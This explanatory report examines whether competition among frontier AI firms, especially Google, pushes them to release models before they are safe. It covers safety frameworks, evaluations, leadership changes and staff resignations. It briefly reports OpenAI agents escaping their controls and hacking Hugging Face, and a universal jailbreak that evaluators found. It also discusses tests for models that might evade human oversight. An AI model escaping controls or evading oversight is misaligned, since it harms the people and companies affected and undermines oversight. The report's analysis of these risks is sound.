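# Competition between large AI firms and the risk of releasing powerful AI before it is safe

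## The firms, their models and the decision to release

Six American companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft) compete to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence. Their main products are large AI models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, code and images and can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. Critics say the competition leads the companies to release frontier models before anyone knows they are safe. Much of the criticism is directed at Google, which designs its own chips, rents out computing power, trains its own models and puts them into products that billions of people use.

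### The competitors and their money

At the end of October 2026, three of the six firms had models with nearly equal scores on an index that combines nine benchmark tests. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 59, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at 57. Meta's Muse model scored 50. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 34, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Microsoft also trains models, but it matters in this competition mostly because it invests in other firms' models and sells them.

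The firms earn money from models mainly by selling subscriptions to individuals and businesses and by charging software developers for each token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. According to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*, Google charged developers $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written until the end of November 2026, and planned to double both prices on December 1. A programming job in which Carbon reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would therefore cost $4 in November and $8 in December. Developers can often switch to another firm's model with modest effort, so a firm that pulls ahead can grow very fast and its rivals can lose business quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from a rate of $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion a year by April 2026, mostly because of its programming product, Claude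 Code.

That last figure comes from DT Next's *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. The rivals also finance and supply one another, which complicates their competition. Google had already invested $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and another $1 billion in 2025, according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. In April 2026 it promised $10 billion more in cash, plus $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain milestones, and agreed to provide five gigawatts of computing power from 2027. Anthropic runs partly on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. To sell more of those chips, Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres that it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to Dina's *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (2026). Google can also buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares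 at the listing price when the company goes public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Amazon has its own deal with Anthropic, worth up to $25 billion.

Google gains when Anthropic does, because it owns shares in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. A win for Anthropic is therefore not a total loss for Google, but the two firms are still rivals, since Gemini and Claude compete for the same programmers and business customers.

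### Who runs AI at Google

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded DeepMind, led the division until August 2026 and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, describes this role as strategic and advisory. Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, came back from retirement to work on Gemini. His formal power comes from his shares, which together with Page's carry roughly half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

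It is harder to say who at Google can stop a release. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that is meant to guard against extreme risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Google's written policy leaves the final decision on a risky model to "the appropriate governance function". The policy's governance chapter is one paragraph long and names no person or committee.

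### From training to the model card

The policy is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A *safety framework* is a firm's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released just before Carbon, shows how the policy applies over a model's lifetime.

The first step is training, in which the model learns general patterns from a vast collection of data and engineers then refine its behaviour with examples and feedback. They save versions along the way, and after a round of refinement Google checks whether the newest version has gained important abilities.

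*Internal deployment* is a firm's own use of a model, before or without public release. When Google announced Argon, its engineers were already using the model to find bugs and move large codebases, and a team of Argon agents had freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Thousands of employees had access, Mynavi News reported in *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). Google was also using an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, internally in May 2026, and that model missed its planned June release. Under the framework, Google must complete the full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities before the first *external* deployment, so internal use can start sooner. Google requires safeguards for internal use only where it rates that use as high-risk and the danger is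 that the model escapes human control or speeds up AI research. A firm can therefore use a model, including to build the next one, before releasing it to the public.

Google's safety tests check whether a model has reached what the company calls a critical capability level. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets an alert threshold below each level, which should give it a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time, as real attackers would. If the model reaches the alert threshold, specialists study it and build safeguards. They train it to refuse certain requests, and they monitor accounts and patch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusals. They then test the safeguards by attacking them. For a model that has reached a critical level, Google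 also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

*External evaluators*, which are bodies outside the firm, do some of the testing. Examples are the American non-profit METR and the UK AI Security Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

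A firm can save the most time by cutting back on this testing. It can run fewer tests, give outside testers less time, or give them an unfinished version. It can also decide that a new version differs too little from the last one to need a full assessment. Google makes that decision itself, and has to do so often, since Carbon arrived two weeks after Argon's wide release.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30. Google first released Argon in a limited preview to trusted cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program, while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. A limited preview lets a firm fix its safeguards before millions of people try to break them. It can also let a firm avoid a full assessment, which Google may skip for a low-risk deployment to "a small number of trusted testers" if its governance function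 accepts the risk.

*Public release* means making a model available to customers or the public, including as a "preview" or "experimental" version. Google released Argon publicly around mid-October, about two weeks after the announcement. On October 13, Google published its own account of the precautions, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

The last item is the *model card*, the document a firm publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks. Some firms call it a system card, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses "model report" for both. Argon's card has 14 pages and its separate safety report has 217. A firm can save time by releasing the model before publishing the card, as Fortune (2025) found Google had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers are then using the model before outsiders can check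 what the tests found, though a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late.

### Why "safe" is a judgement

None of the tests in this sequence can establish that a model is safe, so Google decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards, is acceptable. It weighs how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. Google acknowledges that this involves "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

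*Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Google's finding that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, approaches Google's critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological weapons information. Google also could not rule this out for a lower warning level, which covers models that might evade human oversight. Google released Argon because it judged that the safeguards dealt with these dangers. That judgment may well be right, but some of the inputs are close to guesswork. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

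Google's judgement of misuse risk also depends on its rivals' models. If another public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may reason that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every firm follows it, the least careful firm lowers the safety standard for the rest.

The judgement can also go out of date as people find new jailbreaks, attach new tools, or discover unknown abilities in a model that had looked harmless. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix for the most serious cyber requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards are now good enough.

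According to Mowshowitz, firms everywhere are moving towards "holistic" assessments, in which they run many tests and then make an overall judgement. In his view this works where the safety culture is strong and fails completely where it isn't. He finds the leading laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but notes that none of them will commit to anything in advance. A firm in a hurry can therefore judge the remaining risk acceptable a few weeks sooner than it otherwise would have, without breaking a rule.

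### The basic worry

Suppose two firms have equally good models and each would like another month of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers and the public is safer. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Each may therefore release early, even though both would rather they both waited. *Race dynamics* refers to the effect of each firm's fear of falling behind on its speed and caution. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers", pressures that make every other danger from AI more likely, because competition pushes firms to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Google concedes part of the point in its framework, writing that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

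### Three positions and four disputes

Google's harshest critics say that its leaders understand the dangers of AI and speak about them in public, but speed up anyway, whatever the consequences. These critics can cite Pichai's memo of August 2026, with its call to "accelerate all this work".

The firms reply that a company can compete and still be safe. Kavukcuoglu said at Carbon's launch that Google was advancing capabilities faster "while strengthening our safeguards in tandem". Their defenders add that a careful firm has to stay at the frontier, or less careful firms will set the standard.

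Others want the firms to work together to slow the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They call this *pacing*. They mostly don't ask one company to stop alone, because its rivals would take its place.

Which of these views is right depends on four disputed questions.

- **Does competition make firms less careful?** A firm may cut its tests to win customers, but a harmful release can also cost it customers and bring lawsuits. Formal models of races help to show when one pressure outweighs the other.
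- **Have rivals changed what firms release, and when?** Two launches in the same week may be a reaction or a coincidence, since models take months to build. Better evidence would be a launch date that moved, a test that a firm cut short, or a model that it held back.
- **Have the firms kept their safety commitments?** A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise on safety that no law enforces. The most important are the *Seoul commitments*, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google and other firms signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. If firms drop such promises when they become costly, the case for trusting their judgement gets weaker.
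- **Can competitors hold each other to a slower pace?** Each firm would need to know that the others were really slowing down, and internal deployment is hard to see from outside. The firms would also need some answer to companies that stay out of the agreement, including those in China.

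## The charge that Google's leaders push forward at all costs

The sharpest criticism of Google's leaders comes from people who have worked for them. None of these critics seems to have said explicitly that the leaders push forward "at all costs". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, used nearly that phrase in September 2026, but about the race in general. He wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps how serious the stakes are. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Pachocki also believed that no lab, including OpenAI, had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

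Scott Jenson came closer to accusing Google itself when he wrote in May 2024, a month after leaving the company, that its AI projects came from "a stone cold panic that they are getting left behind". His post, which Willison (2024) quotes, described a fear at Google that someone else would build an all-purpose phone assistant first. He was complaining about badly motivated products, though, and didn't mention danger. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2023), Google employees had said the company was compromising on harm prevention to catch up with ChatGPT.

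Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team and resigned in June 2026, after Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Writing as turntrout in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he points out that Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had pledged in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. "Pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power," he writes. Turner reports that Hassabis says nothing has changed about Google's principles, and replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons from them. René Mayrhofer, a senior engineer in Android security, also resigned over military work and what he saw as a retreat from ethical commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*.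 Both men accuse Google's leaders of giving up principles under pressure, but not of releasing models too early.

The full charge, that Google's leaders know the dangers and speed up anyway, therefore has to be inferred from several pieces of evidence. The claim that they know the dangers is easy to support. In July 2026 Hassabis wrote that frontier AI was advancing faster than society's ability to understand its risks. In September he endorsed an essay on pacing by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that chief scientists and co-founders from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement asking the US government to support work on pacing. The claim that Google's leaders speed up anyway is harder to prove, because it depends on what they do inside the company.

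### Calls for speed

At a strategy meeting on December 18, 2024, Pichai told employees to "internalize the urgency of this moment" and said that Google had to "move faster as a company". *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'* (Ma, 2024) summarises audio of the meeting that CNBC obtained. Pichai said that the stakes were high and that 2025 would be critical. He wanted to close the gap with competitors on the Gemini app, and said that the biggest focus for the coming year would be bringing the app to more consumers. The recording is good evidence of pressure to ship products, though most chief executives with a product in second place would probably have given a similar speech. In the passages that CNBC reported, Pichai didn't ask anyone to cut a safety test.

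Sergey Brin went further two months later in a memo to the staff who work on Gemini. The New York Times reported that he told them the final race to AGI was under way and that about 60 hours a week was the most productive amount to work. According to The Verge, he also complained that Google's products had too many filters and wanted the company to trust its users more. Of all these calls, that complaint comes closest to asking for weaker safeguards. But a filter that blocks harmless questions serves a very different purpose from the dangerous-capability tests in Google's safety framework, such as those for knowledge of biological weapons.

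Long hours had become normal on some teams by the summer of 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" because "it is a race". The engineer thought that constant crunch time doesn't work well and burns people out. Google replied that AI is an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about their work. The engineer was talking about morale, not safety, although exhausted people make mistakes and some of those could be in safety work.

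At a town hall with hundreds of employees in April 2026, soon after Anthropic had previewed its Claude Mythos model, Brin urged DeepMind to move faster. This account comes from one anonymous source in a Reuters report in The Indian Express. A source also told Reuters that Brin had used his informal power as a co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. If the source is right, this matters more for safety than any speech about urgency, since Google's own framework treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement and didn't make him available for an interview.

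The money at stake adds to the pressure. Google expected to spend between $180 billion and $190 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, nearly double the year before. Its president and chief investment officer, Ruth Porat, explained the spending at a conference in May by saying, "You don't want to be behind the curve." Observer's *Google Investment Chief Ruth Porat Breaks Down the Tech Giant’s $190B A.I* (2026) reports that she also argued in the interview that Google cares about getting things right, because a parent who asks about medicine for a feverish child in the middle of the night needs a correct answer.

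Google's executives have two better replies to the charge of haste. The first concerns 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google had no public rival. Nick Fox, who runs Google's search business, told Smith (2026) in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* that it would not have been right to throw caution to the wind and launch sooner. The second concerns Gemini 4 Argon. In October 2026, Pichai told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that "We took our time with it," and that Google had spent longer on Argon than on earlier models because of its capabilities. If that is accurate, Google gave up some time for safety while it was losing the race. But Pichai didn't say how much longer the testing took, or whether anyone at Google had wanted more.

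### The change at the top of DeepMind

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the daily running of DeepMind from Hassabis. Critics can read this as Google sidelining a leader who had restrained it. Reuters reported that Hassabis had sometimes worked against projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or a better position in the race, although his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu had a reputation inside Google for being more attuned to commercial needs, and he was already DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud. He also had Brin's backing, one source told Reuters.

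The language of the announcement fits this reading. "We have to accelerate all this work," Pichai wrote to employees, adding that DeepMind had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind must operate with "absolute intention and velocity" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Jeff Dean left the same day to start a research company. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

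The quotations look less damning in context. Kavukcuoglu began his statement by saying that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". In the memo by Pichai and Hassabis, "all this work" follows a list that includes computing power, Search, YouTube, Cloud, the Gemini app and robotics, so Pichai was asking for speed across most of Google's business. In the next sentence he wrote that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI, and he gave Hassabis that job full-time. Hassabis wrote in the same memo that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right".

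The change was also smaller than it looked. Five sources told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* summarises a Semafor report that Hassabis stepped back from daily operations about a year before the announcement and that nobody forced him out. He reportedly found management unfulfilling. Google's recent models were therefore already Kavukcuoglu's responsibility, so release decisions probably wouldn't change sharply after August 5.

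DeepMind did move closer to the rest of Google. Kavukcuoglu did not get Hassabis's title of chief executive. Employees told Nolan that many colleagues were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet, and one engineer called the change a small step in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

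Who can block a release matters more for safety, and Google's framework doesn't specify this. A spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind, presumably including some about releases. Pichai also expects him to deliver the Gemini models. One executive can do both jobs well, but he has to weigh any delay against his own deadlines. Hassabis, who endorsed pacing a month later, now only advises him.

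### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

Later in August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect the people who use them. Some of its members told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises the Journal's story. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that employees also worried the team would get worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

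Google once made much the same argument as these employees. In April 2024 it moved other responsible-AI teams *into* DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. If being closer helped the testers in 2024, being farther away would probably hurt them in 2026. Testers who sit near the engineers can hear about a new ability while a model is still in training. Testers elsewhere may have to wait for a finished version, when a launch date may already be set and problems are harder to fix.

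There is also an argument for the move. A testing team that reports to the people who build the model depends on them for its budget and promotions, and a team outside that division may find it easier to deliver bad news. This argument would be much stronger if Google had moved the team to an independent audit or risk department, because global affairs has to defend the models to governments and so has its own reasons to want good news about them. Google has at least promised to keep supporting the team's outside publications, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*.

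Safety work was also less independent of policy work under the old arrangement than the criticism implies. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a short biography of a DeepMind vice-president, describes him as overseeing the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. So at least some of DeepMind's safety staff already answered to a lawyer who also ran policy. The move mainly takes them out of the division that builds the models.

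This evidence bears most directly on safety checks, but it shows only a risk that they will weaken. None of these accounts describes a test that Google dropped or shortened because of the move. Argon, which Google announced about a month later, still came with a long safety report. That is mildly reassuring, though much of the testing may have been done, or at least begun, before the move. The next few Gemini models will provide better evidence, particularly if outsiders can learn how early the team gets to see them.

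### Contracts that forbid criticism

In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that employment contracts at DeepMind in London forbid staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to NDTV, the newspaper reviewed the contracts and interviewed two current employees. The clauses came to light because Sofia Liguori, a former employee, told the BBC that she had ignored hers to speak against Google's work on military AI. Colleagues in Britain then checked their contracts and found similar wording. Dozens of them discussed the clauses on an internal messaging platform, some by posting an emoji of "1984", after George Orwell's novel.

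A Google executive told employees that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that contracts for new hires no longer ban criticism after they leave. The two employees who spoke to the Post want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. British law already protects whistleblowers who speak in the public interest, but one of them argued that an unenforceable clause can only be there "to basically intimidate people".

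The clauses matter because they affect what outsiders can learn, not because they make any model less safe. Much about release decisions is hidden from outsiders, who would often learn of a skipped test only if an employee told them. The clauses also make the silence of former employees harder to interpret. If nobody who has left DeepMind describes a reckless launch, there may not have been one, or some of the people who know about it may have signed a contract.

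Employees have spoken publicly about AI in general. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, has said there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A ban on disparaging Google would still allow a statement like that, because it criticises nobody in particular, but it could stop an employee from saying which Google launch was too early and who approved it.

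### Three resignations

Three people who left DeepMind in the summer and autumn of 2026 publicly explained why. The press often grouped them with Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. The three from Google were much less specific about their company than Coxon was about his.

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, left in July and announced his departure on September 14. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said little about Google except that he had "witnessed AI development first hand" there. The rest of his warning was about the whole industry. Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that he believed AI could kill everyone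 and that time to prevent this might be running out, and that he wanted companies to coordinate "to avoid this manic race". He cited an incident at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Google did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours.

Josh Engels worked on the same subject in DeepMind's AGI safety team and left in late August to join METR, one of the external evaluators. He said that he had enjoyed his work at Google and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. 刘 (2026) reports in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* that his best-known line, "There are no adults in the room", comes from an interview in which he described everyone in the industry as swept along by money and competition. Engels has long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and he worries most about recursive self-improvement.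 According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, he thinks nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliable enough for it. Brin has reportedly steered resources to this work, so Engels's objection applies to Google, but he made it about AI companies in general.

Robert O'Callahan, who said the most about Google, built tools for designing chips there. He resigned on September 25 because his team's goal was to make AI "much cheaper and low-latency" and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that wouldn't speed up AI, according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*. He also considered staying to influence events from inside but decided the effect was not significant, Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reports. Google declined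 to comment on his departure, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026).

O'Callahan's view was more guarded than some headlines suggested. He thought the risk of disaster was real and probably high enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future "inherently irresponsible", but he didn't think disaster was certain. He believed that the people inside AI companies who warn about the dangers were sincere, and had seen no solid evidence that they exaggerate to raise share prices. He said that his exit had nothing to do with the other resignations and that the timing was a coincidence, as he had been planning for a while to leave before a backpacking trip.

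O'Callahan's most useful testimony is almost a year older. In the autumn of 2025, while he still worked for Google, he spent three weeks visiting DeepMind's offices and asked colleagues what they thought about the dangers of AI. Most of them believed that AGI was coming quickly and doubted that it would be good for humanity overall. *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) records their reason for building it anyway: "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better". He didn't think he had met anyone who was strongly confident that things would turn out well. He urged colleagues to push for regulation, or at least to "weaken Google's resistance to it".

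This is race dynamics at the level of individual employees, who would prefer that nobody did the work but do it anyway because others will. O'Callahan chose whom to talk to, raised the subject every time, and was open about his own fears, so his conversations can't be treated as a survey. They are also evidence about staff rather than leaders. He nearly had a chance to talk to Kavukcuoglu, who is now in charge, at a social event but lost his nerve, so we can't know from his account how Kavukcuoglu would have answered.

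In their published statements, none of the three describes Google cutting a test short or releasing a model against the advice of its safety staff. Chughtai and Engels worked in safety and might well have heard of such a case. Their silence is only limited evidence that there wasn't one, since people leave things out when they resign, and some may have signed the clauses described above.

### Too fast or too slow?

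Many people inside and around Google complain of the opposite, that it moves too slowly. Four sources told Reuters that bureaucracy made Google release models more slowly than nimbler rivals, a claim on which Google declined to comment. After Google announced a change of AI leadership in August, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that the company "needs to catch up on frontier coding" to be competitive. Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google, declared it "so over" for the company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes both remarks and notes that Google didn't blame the leadership change on late models. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on the day of the announcement.

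Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro for months after tests showed that the model trailed its rivals, particularly in coding. A company that wanted to release regardless of the consequences could have shipped it in June. The delay shows that Google's leaders will miss a public deadline when they think a model isn't good enough. It doesn't show that they were being careful about safety, because the reported reasons were commercial.

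The two complaints are more compatible than they first appear. Pichai and Brin called for speed because they thought Google was behind, and a firm that is behind has the most to gain from cutting corners. So Google's leaders may want to rush now even though the company was slow in the past. But that slowness also means much of the evidence for the charge has an innocent explanation: executives at a large, bureaucratic company were trying to get products released.

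| Evidence | Pressure to move fast | Weaker safety checks | Google too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai's speech, December 2024 | Strong, from a recording | None | Yes, he wanted to close a gap |
| Brin's memo and town hall | Strong for the memo; one anonymous source for the town hall | Slight, from his complaint about filters | Yes, he wanted to catch up |
| New leadership, August 2026 | Strong, in the leaders' own words | Indirect: the head of Gemini has the final say at DeepMind | Yes, it followed missed deadlines |
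| Responsibility team's move | None | The most direct evidence, but of a risk | No |
| Non-disparagement clauses | None | Indirect: staff may fear to report problems | No |
| The three resignations | Mostly about the industry; O'Callahan also about Google's chips | No specific case at Google | No |

There is strong evidence that Google is under competitive pressure, which the company hardly disputes, but there is less evidence that its safety checks have weakened, and it mostly concerns who reports to whom. To show that Google's leaders push forward "at all costs", a critic would need a case in which they knew about a serious safety problem and released the model anyway, or refused their testers the time to look for one. The closest case is the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there Google failed to publish results on time, which could have happened even if the tests were thorough.

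## The case that a firm can compete and still be safe

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks that competing at the frontier leaves the company better prepared for dangerous abilities, because it sees them early. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that lawsuits and lost customers already punish a careless lab, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says that market forces are enough without new laws. If Zuckerberg and Huang are right, rivals don't need to agree on a slower pace, because each firm will slow down by itself when a model is dangerous.

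### An early look at new abilities

In his October 2026 interview, Pichai told Kantrowitz that a company at the frontier sees new abilities before others do, "which helps you better prepare for the future". Suppose a model in training turns out to be good at finding flaws in banking software. Its maker, unlike a firm a year behind, can teach the model to refuse such requests, set up monitoring and warn the banks before anyone else has a model with the same ability.

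Pichai was much more moderate than Huang and didn't claim that this is enough to make Google's models safe. He said that alignment research still has "clear gaps", so Google also monitors models in real time, invests in isolating them, and lets business customers decide what data a model can reach. He thought it was reasonable to worry. He wants common standards and independent evaluators for the industry, much as companies have accounting standards and auditors, and he expects regulation to play a part.

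Google also gives up short-term cloud revenue to keep computing power for frontier research, Pichai said. Its cloud business grew by 82% in the latest quarter, according to Big Technology, so the sacrifice is probably large. This shows that Google will give up revenue for a long-term aim, but the aim here is capability, and Pichai didn't say how much of the computing power goes to safety.

How useful an early look is depends on how long a firm waits between discovering an ability and selling it. With Google, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly level in the autumn of 2026, the leader's head start may be only weeks. Each of the three can also use Pichai's argument to justify pushing ahead, which brings closer the dangerous abilities that the early look is supposed to warn it about.

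### How close is self-improvement?

The time to prepare would shrink further if models began to build their successors. Pichai said that Google is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and that AI agents currently help human researchers with parts of the work. Sergey Brin had sounded more bullish earlier that month, saying that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" and that its researchers and the model now worked "hand in hand" on the next version. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports both remarks. Both can be true, because Google can have started the process and still be far from its end.

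Google's own figures from the same month fit Pichai's caution better. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises the relevant part of the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of the changes. Engineers handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. Google's index of Gemini's progress, which covers 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Google concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole and that the risk was low for now. It based this partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, which is weak evidence for such an important judgement.

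By late November Google's account had changed. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement partly explained the Gemini 4 models' jump in ability and faster release. He gave no details, and also credited investments DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. He said Google would never give up human oversight entirely. Most of the researchers the firm Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months.

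Self-improvement would shorten the time for preparation just as AI's abilities became more dangerous. This weakens the argument that an early look helps people prepare, though Pichai could still be right about the end state.

### Liability and the market

In a post on X on September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg argued that every lab has both the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace. He was replying to the call that month for a coordinated slowdown. He expects users to reject agents that don't follow their instructions, so that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and he says labs also face "significant" liability if their models cause harm. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports that he gave the example of Meta's Muse, which the company had delayed to strengthen its security. According to Mathur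 (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, the delay lasted several months, and Meta did not ask other labs to wait.

Zuckerberg recommended two further steps that a lab can take alone. It can bring in independent evaluators, which he called industry best practice, and it can spend most of its computing power on serving people instead of on self-improving AI.

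If his account of the delay is right, Muse is a case of a firm slowing down on its own. But Google reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because of weak performance. Outsiders can't easily tell a delay for safety from a delay for quality, and a firm has good reason to say it is working on safety when its model is performing poorly.

In another example, OpenAI announced ten days after Zuckerberg's post that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". So a leading firm can pause training without a treaty or a court order. But OpenAI paused about two months after the discovery that its agents had broken into another company, and Zuckerberg's argument depends on firms slowing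 down before an accident.

Meta's recent history also doesn't fit well with Zuckerberg's view. In August, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed to stronger child-safety measures and then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Meta presumably didn't want the measures to put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Zuckerberg rejected a similar argument for coordination a few weeks later.

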